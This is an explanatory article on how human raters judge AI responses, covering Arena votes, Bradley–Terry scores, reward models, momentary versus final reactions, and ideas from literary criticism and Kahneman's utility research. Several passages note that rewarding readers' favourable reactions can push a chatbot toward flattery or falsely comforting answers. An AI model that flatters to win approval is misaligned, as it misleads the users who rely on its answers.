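# Human raters' momentary reactions as a measure of AI response quality

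## How people score AI responses and what a momentary reaction is

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what an AI system produces. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a person usually reads a question and one or more answers, then gives a score or picks a favourite. Developers use the results to rank models and to train new ones.

People nearly always give their score or choice after reading the whole response, but they also react as they read. One sentence may settle a doubt, and the next may irritate them. Both AI research and the psychology of judgement bear on whether these momentary reactions are evidence of how good an answer is, and how they compare with the final verdict or with the person's opinion after acting on the answer.

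### The usual procedure

The standard method for scoring AI responses is pairwise comparison. A rater reads a prompt (the question or instruction to the model) and two responses to it, and says which is better. The recorded choice is called a preference label.

The best-known public collection of such labels comes from Arena, a website that began as a student project at Berkeley under the name Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how it worked in 2023 and 2024. A visitor typed any prompt and read answers from two unnamed models side by side. They could then vote for either answer, declare a tie or choose "both are bad". Only after the vote did the site reveal which models had written the answers. The procedure is much the same today. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the total in 2026 at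 more than 82 million votes.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had raters compare answers instead of marking each one because they could not expect a large and varied public to apply one grading standard. Later evidence supports this choice. A vote for A over B is a relative verdict, and A may still be a poor answer, whereas a voter who chooses "both are bad" is judging the answers against a private standard of what is acceptable. Chen and colleagues followed about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%, so voters had become harder to please. Yet they went on ranking the models as before: in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

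Paid annotators follow more detailed instructions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators rated responses for an Nvidia dataset. Each annotator read a prompt and two responses, and scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then rated their preference from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better) and gave a written reason. The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. Annotators could avoid choosing only by declaring neither response valid.

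Three to five people were meant to judge each pair, and they agreed only moderately, with agreement of 0.489 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.878 after the researchers dropped outlying judgements and pairs on which annotators split, so the labels in the published training set are consistent partly because of this cleaning. In 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them, a preference that the scores did not reflect.

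### From choices to scores

To turn a heap of choices into a ranking, most evaluators use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden score, q, and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB)))

Suppose A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 raters should choose A. With equal scores the chance is 0.5, and with a gap of 2 it is about 0.88. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 0.73, so we can infer only the differences between scores from votes.

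In practice, the votes are known, and a computer searches for the scores that make those votes most probable. If A beats B in 73 votes out of 100, the best estimate of the gap between their scores is about 1. The method can also rank items that nobody has compared directly. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 88% of the time. Arena's *FAQ* likens the system to the Elo ratings of chess players.

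A leaderboard scores whole models, but training requires a score for each response. Developers get these scores from a reward model, which learns from preference labels to predict which responses people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the common method. Developers replace the final output layer of an existing language model with one that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. They then adjust the model so that the responses people chose get higher numbers than the ones they rejected, with larger corrections for worse predictions. Suppose the reward model predicts a 0.73 chance that a rater will prefer response A to response B. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.73); if the rater chose B, it is 1.31.

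Finally, the developers train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it responded before this training. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Arena uses a reward model, trained on millions of its own votes, to place new models on the leaderboard before enough people have voted.

All of this relies on one label per pair, which records only which response the rater preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of rated conversations. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years earlier. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the longer answer. The correct name may have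 decided it, or the full sentence or the advice to check may also have pleased them. The label and its effect on the reward model are the same in every case. The label also doesn't record which part of the response won the rater over. The reward model usually gives its score at the end of the text, so it also rates the response as a whole.

The score q therefore summarizes what influenced the raters. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, similarly describes the score as representing whatever aspects of the response the annotator was using. Calling q "quality" requires a further argument.

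### Three moments of judgement

A **momentary reaction** is a rater's response to part of a text while reading it. The rater may report it, such as by marking a sentence, or a researcher may infer it from behaviour such as a pause. A **post-hoc rating** is a score or choice the rater gives after reading the whole response, pair or conversation. A **judgement after use** is one the person makes after acting on the answer or seeing its outcome.

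| Familiar case | What the person has to go on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A wince at a condescending sentence | The text so far | Momentary reaction |
| A thumbs-up under a finished answer | One whole response | Post-hoc rating |
| An arena vote | Two whole responses, sometimes after several turns | Post-hoc rating |
| A review a week later, by someone who followed the advice | The response and what came of it | Judgement after use |
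| A review a week later, by someone who never tried the advice | A memory of the response | Post-hoc rating, given late |

The last two rows differ because a person may rate a response again later without having used it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to ask eight people to rate chatbot conversations soon after they took place, for usefulness, clarity, accuracy and several other qualities. The extension asked again, 44 hours later on average, when an email on a related subject suggested that the person might have acted on the advice. The researchers call the email a proxy because it doesn't prove that the person did so. Using a response can reveal problems that weren't apparent on reading it. One participant's recipe, which was not among the rated conversations, looked helpful on the screen, but cooking from it took some help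 from YouTube, and the meal was disappointing.

A rating that someone gives right after a chat is post-hoc, because they have already seen the whole response. Researchers often call such ratings "immediate", which can be misleading.

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's arena of the same name, where users can react to a single message, for example with a thumbs-up, or vote on the whole conversation. The arena's leaderboard draws on both. A reaction to a message comes during the conversation, but it is still a post-hoc rating of that message, because the user can give it after reading to the end. Reactions can therefore show which reply pleased a user, but not which sentence in it did.

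### Three kinds of sequence

"Order" can refer to three different things in this research, and studies of one are easy to mistake for studies of another:

- **Sentences within a response.** An answer may open with its best advice or close with it.
- **Responses within a comparison.** One of the two answers comes first, or stands on the left.
- **Turns or trials within a session.** A turn is one exchange in a continuing conversation. A trial is one complete rating task, usually with a fresh prompt, and a rater may do many in a sitting.

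In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), raters were given the conversation so far and then two responses, one after the other, either as text or as speech. They rated each response on a slider from 1 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect") that hid the number, then chose a winner or declared a tie. Each rater was assigned 20 conversations. People in the speech group had to play every clip to the end the first time, so they heard the sentences in a fixed order, while people reading text could skip ahead or go back. The researchers varied the order of the responses and the order of the conversations so they could estimate the effect of each separately. They collected ratings only for whole responses, so the data cannot be used to identify which sentence raised or lowered a score.

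Arena votes are harder to interpret. The site shows the two answers side by side, so a vote does not record which one the visitor read first. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the same two models answer follow-up questions until the visitor votes, and the site then draws new models for the next response, even within the same chat. A chat can therefore contain several comparisons, each of which may span several turns. Arena acknowledges that a final vote may reflect something earlier in the conversation and that the reason for the vote is difficult to isolate.

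The claim that "the last thing counts more" could refer to the closing sentence of a response, the second response in a pair or the latest turn in a conversation. Raters sometimes favour a response because of its position in the pair, but this isn't evidence about closing sentences, which raters read as part of a single response.

### What "quality" can mean

People who call a response good may have any of several things in mind:

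- **Correctness:** its claims are true.
- **Usefulness:** it helps the person do what they set out to do.
- **Clarity:** the person can follow it without effort.
- **Enjoyment:** it is pleasant to read.
- **Effect on the user's life:** the person is better or worse off for having had it.

A response can be good in one way and bad in another. A travel plan can help someone choose between hotels but list the wrong prices, and a flattering reply may be pleasant to read but lead to a worse decision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and that two reasonable raters may disagree. Instructions partly settle what raters are judging. Nvidia's annotators, for example, rated correctness and helpfulness on separate scales. In an arena vote, each visitor decides what "better" means, so Termignon and colleagues present their leaderboard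 as a picture of relative user preferences rather than of performance on particular tasks.

The senses of quality also differ in when a person can judge them. A reader knows at once whether a sentence is clear or pleasant, but can judge whether it is correct only if they already know the answer or are willing to check. They may not know whether advice is useful until they have tried it. Anyone who claims that momentary reactions measure quality therefore has to specify which sense they mean.

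### An example: the bread that failed to rise

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread failed to rise and gets two six-sentence answers that make the same six points in opposite order. A rater who bakes with white flour and knows little about yeast scores their reaction to each sentence from −3 (strongly unfavourable) to +3 (strongly favourable). This scale applies to a single sentence, whereas the Nvidia scale compares two responses.

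| Sentence | Place in first answer | Place in second answer | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir some of the yeast into warm water with a little sugar; if no foam appears within ten minutes, it is probably dead. | 1 | 6 | +2 |
| Dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen, so leave it somewhere warm until it has doubled in size. | 2 | 5 | +2 |
| Too much salt slows yeast down, so weigh the salt. | 3 | 4 | +1 |
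| Wholemeal dough tends to rise less than white. | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Many factors can affect how bread rises. | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Experienced bakers rarely have this problem. | 6 | 1 | −1 |

The first answer therefore gets the reactions +2, +2, +1, 0, −1, −1, and the second gets −1, −1, 0, +1, +2, +2. Both make the same claims, so they are equally correct and give a baker who reads to the end the same advice. The second may be a little less clear because it opens with two empty sentences. Still, the same reactions in a different order can lead to a different overall rating.

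Readers' reactions to a sentence can depend on where it appears, although the example treats them as fixed. Someone who has just learned how to test yeast may shrug off the remark about experienced bakers, while someone who sees that remark first may read the rest in a worse mood.

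## The argument that momentary reactions are evidence of quality

If a rater has the same six reactions to two answers about bread but gives the answers different overall ratings, an evaluator has to decide which record to trust. People who side with the reactions may be making any of three claims:

- **Evidence:** a favourable reaction makes it more likely that the response is good.
- **Constitution:** favourable reactions are what the quality of a response consists in.
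- **Training target:** developers get better models by rewarding responses that draw favourable reactions.

Each claim can be true without the others. Reactions can be evidence that a response is correct, but they don't make it correct. An expert's frown at a date is good evidence that the date is wrong, but the date would still be wrong if no expert had read it.

Enjoyment is different, because an enjoyable answer is one that people enjoy reading. Even so, the reactions an evaluator collects may be poor evidence of it. They often come from a paid annotator, who may be reading the twentieth answer of the afternoon and may feel differently from the person who asked the question. A hospital might also accept that readers' reactions determine whether an answer is enjoyable and still not want its chatbot to maximise enjoyment.

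Training changes the responses that people react to, so it can also change how well their reactions indicate quality. Suppose a chatbot's accurate answers currently tend to please readers most, which makes reactions good evidence of accuracy. If a developer rewards pleasing answers, the chatbot will produce more of whatever pleases readers, which may be flattery, and the link between reactions and accuracy may weaken as training continues.

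A signal can also be useful in training when it gives no evidence about which of the current answers is better. If a chatbot's answers are all equally clear and differ only in accuracy, reactions to their clarity can't help anyone pick the better one. But training for accuracy alone might make the chatbot's prose harder to follow, and rewarding favourable reactions to clarity could prevent that.

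### How much one reaction is worth

A reaction is evidence that a response is good if it is more probable when the response is good than when it is poor. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is:

odds after the reaction = odds before × P(reaction | good) / P(reaction | poor)

A rater might react favourably to a sentence with probability 0.7 if the answer is good and 0.5 if it is poor (the figures are invented). If the evaluator initially thinks the answer is equally likely to be good or poor, the odds that it is good are 1 to 1. A favourable reaction multiplies those odds by 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4, which raises the probability that the answer is good from 50% to 58% (1.4 / 2.4). Three independent favourable reactions multiply the odds by 1.4 three times, which gives 2.74 to 1, or a probability of 73%.

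| Reactions | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| One favourable | 1.4 | 58% |
| One unfavourable | 0.6 | 38% |
| Two favourable, one unfavourable, all independent | 1.18 | 54% |
| Three favourable, all independent | 2.74 | 73% |
| Three favourable, all due to one pleasant tone | 1.4 | 58% |

With these figures an unfavourable reaction counts for more than a favourable one, because good answers draw it only three times in ten.

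Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reactions are independent, meaning that once we know whether the answer is good, one reaction doesn't help predict the next. Reactions to the same pleasant tone are not independent. If the tone determines all three, the probability of three favourable reactions is still 0.7 for a good answer and 0.5 for a poor one, so the evaluator learns no more than from a single reaction. If the tone determines them together 90% of the time and they are independent otherwise, the chance that the answer is good rises only to 59%. Hiring more raters doesn't help much if the same tone influences them all. If poor answers have the pleasant tone as often as good ones, reactions to it provide no evidence of quality.

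### Four premises

The argument that reactions are evidence of quality, and worth collecting alongside final ratings, needs four premises:

1. Researchers can record reactions reliably.
2. Reactions respond to the text, and not to its position, its delivery or the rater's mood.
3. Reactions carry information that the final rating loses.
4. The quality of the whole response depends on the quality of its parts.

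An evaluator judging a single sentence needs only the premises that reactions are recorded reliably and that they respond to the text. An evaluator judging the whole response also needs the premise about parts. The premise about lost information matters to an evaluator who already has final ratings and is deciding whether to pay for more data.

Asking raters for a reaction can change it. A rater who has to score every sentence will form opinions about sentences they would otherwise have passed over. Watching readers' behaviour instead avoids this, but a reader may pause because a claim looks wrong or because something interrupted them. Researchers could have the same people react to the same text twice, some weeks apart, and see how often the reactions match. They could also check whether reporting reactions alters judgement by comparing the final ratings of people who reported them with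 those of people who simply read.

Reactions depend on a sentence's position, and some of that dependence is appropriate. Someone who reads the advice about weighing salt for the second time gets less from it, so a weaker reaction is accurate. The argument is weakened when a sentence contributes just as much as before but draws a different reaction because it follows an irritating one or is read aloud in a warmer voice. An experiment could keep the sentences fixed and change their order, the voice or the rater's mood, then keep all of these fixed and change the content. If content accounts for little of the variation in reactions, the argument's premise fails. Someone would still have to judge which effects of order reflect a real change in what a sentence contributes.

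A final rating may also leave reactions out for good reason. By the end of a response, the rater knows more than they did at the second sentence, and may have decided that their early enthusiasm was a mistake. A disagreement between the reactions and the rating doesn't show that the rating has lost information about quality. Showing that would require a measure of quality independent of both.

Omissions are a problem for the premise about parts. If the person with the flat loaf forgot to add yeast, six sentences about cold kitchens and salt could all be true, clear and pleasant, and the answer would still miss the cause. A rater can't react to a missing sentence, though they may notice the gap when they finish. Researchers could test how much this matters by damaging good answers while leaving nearly every sentence intact, for example by deleting a vital step or putting the steps in an impossible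 order. They could then check whether the combined reactions fall as much as an expert's rating of the whole answer.

### When a final rating makes the reactions redundant

Suppose a rater reads three sentences, reacts to each independently with the probabilities above, and gives a thumbs-up if at least two reactions were favourable. The thumbs-up raises the chance that the answer is good from 50% to 61%. An evaluator who also sees the individual reactions can estimate that chance more precisely, at 73% if all three were favourable and 54% if only two were.

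Now suppose the rater's final score is the number of favourable reactions, from 0 to 3. The probability that the response is good is 73% for a score of 3 and 54% for a score of 2. The separate reactions add no further information, because in this example it makes no difference which sentence drew an unfavourable reaction. In general, reactions add no information about quality beyond the final rating if, among responses with the same rating, good and poor ones draw the same reactions equally often. This could happen because raters combine their reactions well, or because what they learn by the end overrides their earlier reactions.

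A measure's **incremental validity** is how much it improves a prediction beyond the measures already available. To test the incremental validity of momentary reactions, researchers would first use the final ratings alone to predict an outside measure of quality, such as an expert's check of the facts. They would then add the reactions and see whether the predictions improved on responses not used to fit either model. The outside measure is essential because, if quality is defined as the final rating, reactions cannot improve the prediction.

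The test also depends on what the final rating records, because reactions can add more to a bare preference label than to the separate scores and written reasons that Nvidia collected. Even reactions that add nothing to the final rating could help a developer find the sentence that needs changing.

### Poems and their readers

Literary critics have argued over whether a reader's responses can tell us about a text. In the 1940s the American critics Wimsatt and Beardsley objected, in *The Affective Fallacy*, to judging a poem by its psychological effects, which they said confused "what it is" with "what it does". They argued that this approach ends in impressionism and relativism, and that the poem itself tends to disappear as an object of judgement. In their view, nobody can refute a reader's report of vivid images or intense feelings, but an objective critic can't use it either.

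They objected mainly to the constitution claim and left room for the evidence claim. They conceded that the more specific an account of an emotion is, the closer it comes to explaining the reasons for the emotion, which lie in the poem, and the better it predicts what other informed readers will feel. Applied to AI responses, this would make a rater's comment nearly useless if it said only "I disliked this sentence", while "this step contradicts the oven temperature you gave earlier" would be evidence that another person could check.

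Stanley Fish turned the supposed fallacy into a method in his 1970 essay "Literature in the Reader: Affective Stylistics." In **affective stylistics**, the critic examines what each word does to the reader at that point, given everything the reader has already taken in. Fish compares the method to a slow-motion camera that can stop on any frame.

Fish's first example is a sentence by the seventeenth-century writer Thomas Browne, which begins "That Judas perished by hanging himself, there is no certainty in Scripture". A reader takes the opening clause as a fact and waits to hear what follows from it. The reader expects "doubt" after "there is no", but the next word is "certainty", and the clause can no longer be taken as fact. Fish then reverses the clauses so that the sentence starts by admitting there is no certainty. This version gives the same information, but it never misleads the reader,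 who stays comfortable throughout. Fish considers this a difference in meaning because he takes the meaning of a sentence to be the reader's whole experience of reading it.

On this view the two bread answers would differ in meaning as well as in effect, but it doesn't follow that either is better. Mailloux (1976), in *Evaluation and Reader Response Criticism*, quotes Fish's statement that the method is "oriented away from evaluation and toward description". Fish admitted that he liked works that unsettled him, and considered ranking literature by how unsettling it is. He decided that such a scale would probably reflect his own psychological needs more than any universal standard.

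Mailloux thought that Fish's method still involved evaluation. Fish's model reader is an "informed" one, whose experience of a sentence he considered better than a less informed reader's, and a method that focuses on readers' choices and reversals encourages critics to prize texts that provoke them. Anyone scoring AI responses faces the same difficulty. A reader of Browne may value being thrown off balance, but someone following a recipe will not. Their reactions could be identical, so evaluators need another standard to decide whether the reaction counts for or against the text.

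Fish used "response" broadly, to include the reader's predictions, judgements and second thoughts as well as feelings. In an extract on the website Shakespeare Navigators, the critic Jonathan Culler remarks that Fish in practice never discusses tears and treats reading as an experience of interpretation. This strengthens the claim that reactions are evidence of quality, since failing to predict what comes next or spotting a contradiction has more to do with the text than pleasure does.

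Other critics questioned whether anyone has the experiences that Fish describes. Mailloux quotes Fish's summary of their complaint, which is that a critic works out the "reader's experience" afterwards, having already solved the problem. The same objection could be made to raters who mark up sentences after finishing a response. The New York Review of Books reports that Fish later called the essay an "early manifesto", and Literariness' *Key Theories of Stanley Fish* (2018) describes his turn to "interpretive communities" and the role of institutions in constructing meaning. If he was right, agreement among annotators who have had the same instructions may show only that they have learned to read in the same way.

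### Kahneman's case for judging by moments

In the study of pleasure and pain, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued for relying on people's momentary reactions over their memories. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes three things that economists and psychologists had called "utility". Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels. Remembered utility is a person's later evaluation of the whole episode. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. When people rate AI responses, these correspond roughly to the momentary reaction, the post-hoc rating and the preference label.

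In one thought experiment, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. His choices therefore don't show that one toaster hurts him every time he uses it.

People with ordinary memories also make mistakes. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) found that 22 of 32 students chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, followed by additional, milder pain. Nothing the students said suggested that the extra pain had any advantage, and the researchers called the choice a mistake.

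If memory is unreliable, we need another way to get from moments to a verdict on the whole. *Back to Bentham* derives one from three conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its total utility.
- Making any moment better never makes the whole worse.
- Replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

Together they imply that the total is a sum over time:

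total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is how good the moment at time t feels, and v is a nondecreasing function that rescales these values, with v(0) = 0. The order of the values doesn't affect the total. If each sentence about bread takes the same time to read and v leaves the scores unchanged, both answers total 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 3. Any difference between their final ratings would then be the rater's error.

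Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, answer the objection that order matters by arguing that the order of events matters but the order of utilities doesn't. Tennis is less fun straight after a rich lunch, so playing first makes for a better day, but the recorded enjoyment of the tennis already reflects this. Similarly, someone who finds the remark about experienced bakers more annoying at the start of an answer should record a lower reaction there, and the sum will reflect that. This argument works only if each moment's rating contains everything relevant to the value of that moment. Kahneman and colleagues say that the ratings must be "sufficient statistics". This is the reverse of the condition for redundancy, since it would make the final rating unnecessary given the momentary ones.

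The philosopher Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, argues that moment ratings can't meet this condition as a general measure of well-being, because people later learn things that bear on how well they were doing. Someone delighted by a rival's failure may later feel ashamed and not count the delight as happiness. In a case Alexandrova takes from L. W. Sumner, a woman is happy with a partner who is secretly using her. When she finds out, her anger lowers her ratings from then on, but the method gives her no way to revise the earlier high ones.

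Alexandrova sees a trade-off between accuracy about the experience and accuracy on reflection, though she doesn't conclude that memory is reliable. She thinks the purpose of the measurement should decide which matters more. For a painful medical procedure, where the pain may be all that matters, the sum of momentary ratings could be the right measure. Where fairness or dignity also matters, she suggests going through the record with the person and letting them update it. Evaluators of AI could do something similar by showing raters their own reactions at the end, inviting corrections and keeping both versions.

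It may also be reasonable to let a few moments dominate a rating. Fredrickson (2002), in *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences*, proposes that people's overall evaluations give the most weight to moments from which they learn a lot about themselves. Her hypothesis concerns emotional episodes, but a rater may likewise have a reason to give one sentence most of the weight if that sentence answers the question.

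In 1999 Kahneman wanted policy to aim at moment-based happiness rather than people's satisfaction with their lives. Later, with Riis, he withdrew the view that people's evaluations of their lives are merely flawed indicators of experience, and recommended measuring both. Kahneman and Riis report a correlation of only 0.38 between women's overall evaluations of their lives and their feelings during a single day, in a survey of 1,018 working women in Texas. They also cite a study of holidays in which remembered enjoyment predicted people's wish to repeat the trip, but enjoyment at the time did not. By 2018 Kahneman had concluded that people want to be satisfied with the story of their lives more than they want to be happy from moment to moment, as he said in an interview quoted in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023).

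### From pleasure to correctness

*Back to Bentham* limits its analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has made pleasure and pain a relevant standard. That judgement is easy to make when people rate AI responses for enjoyment. The standard suits clarity nearly as well, because a reader who feels lost has usually found a real obstacle, although readers can also think they follow an explanation when they don't.

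Raters' reactions are not always evidence of correctness. People are the authority on whether they are in pain, but a rater can be wrong about whether yeast survives boiling water. If the rater can't tell a true sentence from a false one, a favourable reaction is equally probable for both. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so an evaluator who starts at even odds that a sentence is true stays there, however many reactions they collect.

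A favourable reaction can also be evidence that a sentence is false. For example, if raters reacted favourably to 70% of confident false sentences and 50% of cautious true ones, a favourable reaction would lower the chance that a sentence is true from 50% to 42%. Reactions are evidence of correctness only to the extent that raters know the subject or the errors are ones a layperson can spot, such as a contradiction.

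Alexandrova's point about later information is also harder to reject for response quality than for happiness. Readers may disagree about whether the deceived woman was happy before she learned the truth, but a wrong answer is wrong even before the user finds out.

Adding up momentary reactions also rewards padding. Twenty pleasant remarks worth +1 each would raise the total for either bread answer from 3 to 23. *Objective Happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) defined happiness by the average over a period, but the padding would raise the average too, from 0.5 to about 0.9. The highest average would come from keeping a single +2 sentence and deleting all the other advice. More pleasant minutes may well make a holiday better, but a person with a question usually wants to get the answer and return to what they were doing.

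A sum of independent values also cannot represent how parts of an answer depend on each other. Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who hears a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end and says that the noise ruined the experience. They reply that it ruined only the memory, since the half hour of pleasure had already happened. The last line of an answer can do more damage. If it says that the whole method is for dried yeast, and the reader has fresh yeast, the earlier steps were less useful to that reader all along, however much they liked them.

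A procedure may work only if every step is right. If each of six steps independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all six are correct is only 53%. If one step kills the yeast, the other five can't make up for it, but a rater who doesn't know about yeast may react favourably to all six.

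## Reactions that raters report while reading

The most direct way to learn how someone reacts to an answer is to ask them while they read. Researchers either stop readers after each segment and ask for a score, or let them mark the passages they like and dislike. Scoring every segment gives a complete record but keeps interrupting the reader. Marking interrupts less, but the record covers only the passages readers choose to mark.

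### How the two methods work

A rater scoring the first bread answer segment by segment would go through these steps:

1. The screen shows the question and the first sentence, about testing the yeast in warm water.
2. The rater scores their reaction to that sentence, say +2.
3. The next sentence appears, and the rater can no longer change the earlier score.
4. The rater continues in this way to the sixth sentence, then rates the whole answer.

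The rater doesn't know what is coming, so each score can reflect only the text so far.

A rater who marks passages has the whole answer on the screen. They might highlight the remark about experienced bakers, label it "disliked" and tick a reason, such as "adds nothing useful". They might then mark the yeast test as "liked" and leave the other four sentences alone. If a sentence is unmarked, we can't tell whether the rater approved of it, had no opinion or didn't bother to mark it.

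### Literature in seven segments

Su, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LitArc-Bench*, used the segment method with literature. They gave 81 adults in two classes at a Beijing university excerpts from 39 works in Chinese, 30 of them translations. A typical excerpt had about 750 characters, in seven segments. After each segment, readers rated three aspects of how it made them feel, on scales from 1 to 9:

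- **Valence:** from extremely unpleasant to extremely pleasant.
- **Arousal:** from extremely calm to extremely activated.
- **Dominance:** from extremely powerless to extremely in control.

The researchers told readers to give their first impression and not to read ahead or revise earlier answers. Readers filled in paper forms, so the researchers had to trust them to follow these instructions. Each reader completed 1 to 10 questionnaires, and each excerpt had 5 to 17 readers, with an average of 11. Readers gave 9,020 ratings across the 430 questionnaires and left only ten blank.

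Su and colleagues estimated the reliability of these ratings by calculating an intraclass correlation (ICC) for each excerpt. The ICC estimates the share of the variation in a panel's seven average scores that comes from differences between segments that readers in general would notice, rather than from the particular readers on the panel. An ICC of 1 means that a new panel of the same size would produce the same averages, and an ICC of 0 means that the averages contain no information about which segments affect readers more.

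The median intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.531 for valence, 0.262 for arousal and 0.348 for dominance. For 11 of the 39 excerpts, the arousal estimate was below zero. These figures are for whole panels, and one reader's scores are much less reliable. By the standard formula relating reliability to the number of raters, reaching 0.8 would take about 40 readers for valence and more than 120 for arousal, whereas the Nvidia dataset was meant to have three to five people per pair.

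The ICC can be low even when readers feel the same. If an excerpt is equally tense throughout, scores differ little between segments, which lowers the ICC. Readers who feel the same but use the scale differently also lower it. Su and colleagues therefore also correlated each reader's seven scores with the average of the other readers' scores, which ignores differences in how high or low people score overall. The typical correlation was 0.516 for valence, 0.330 for dominance and 0.274 for arousal, which was again the least consistent.

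### Subtracting the effect of position

Readers' arousal depended partly on how far into an excerpt they were. Average arousal across all the excerpts rose from 5.03 at the first segment to 5.71 at the sixth, then fell to 5.64 at the seventh. Su and colleagues predicted each excerpt's scores from the average scores at each position in the other 38. The median correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.470 for arousal, but only 0.167 for valence and 0.268 for dominance.

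The arousal prediction uses nothing from the excerpt itself, yet it correlated better with the panel's scores than a typical reader's scores did with the other readers' scores. This is partly because one person's scores are noisier than an average. Still, an evaluator who found a correlation of 0.47 between an AI model's predictions and readers' arousal couldn't conclude that the model had followed the text.

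Su and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting a baseline:

remaining reaction = panel's average for a segment − average predicted from the other excerpts

Suppose readers give the last segment of one excerpt an average arousal rating of 6.6, while the last segments of the other excerpts average 5.6. Subtracting this baseline leaves a reaction of +1.0. If the segment had also averaged 5.6, the result would be zero, however excited readers felt. For valence and arousal, the baseline also included what the researchers could predict from emotional words, using a Chinese word list that rates each word.

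The researchers then tested whether the remainder was more than noise. Three AI models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) read the excerpts one segment at a time and gave their own ratings. The researchers correlated each model's ratings for an excerpt with the human remainder for that excerpt and with the remainders for the other 38. On all three scales, the typical correlation was 0.447 to 0.573 higher for the matching excerpt. This difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the models' ratings with one average pattern for every excerpt.

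This is good evidence that readers' reactions depend on the particular text, at least when researchers average over a panel. However, subtracting the baseline can remove part of that response. Arousal may rise through an excerpt because writers build tension, in which case the rise is a reaction to the writing, or because readers warm to the task. Everyone read the segments in the same order, so the data can't separate these explanations.

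The same problem would arise with AI answers. If chatbots habitually end with an empty offer of more help, and readers dislike it, that dislike becomes part of the baseline for last sentences. Subtracting that baseline does little harm when comparing two chatbots that share the habit, but a developer who wanted to fix the habit would no longer see that readers dislike it.

Su and colleagues measured feelings about human-written texts, not the quality of AI answers. A passage about a death may be well written because it makes readers feel bad and powerless. An accurate answer about a serious illness might also score low on valence, so a developer who used valence to measure quality would encourage falsely comforting answers.

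### Marking passages in AI responses

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected reactions to AI responses directly. They had a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer demanding questions about online reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. Four annotators saw two responses to each question. They highlighted what they liked or disliked in both, ticked reasons from a list, then chose the better response. The list included reasons such as "It's too wordy" and "It states something that's factually wrong." The researchers had compiled it from a pilot study in which three other people explained their marks in their own words.

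Across 277 responses, the annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked, a ratio of about nine to one. The average mark covered about 80 words, so the marks are often coarser than one score per sentence.

All four annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.47, but their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the annotators weren't necessarily contradicting each other, because nobody had asked them to mark every fault and each might have endorsed the others' marks if asked. Two people can also object to the same thing but start their highlights a few words apart.

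People agree much more on which words to mark when they know what the marks are for. In *LiTEx* (2025), a study of how people explain their judgements about pairs of sentences, two annotators highlighted the words that supported a ready-made explanation. Their highlights had an overlap of 0.889, where 1 means identical. These texts were much shorter than a chatbot's answer, which makes high overlap easier to reach, but the result still suggests that the annotators of AI responses differed mainly in what they chose to comment on.

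Even marks that record errors can be unreliable. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 marks that people had made on texts generated from data and judged only 49 fully correct. The paper accepts the extra noise because marks give developers more to act on than a score does.

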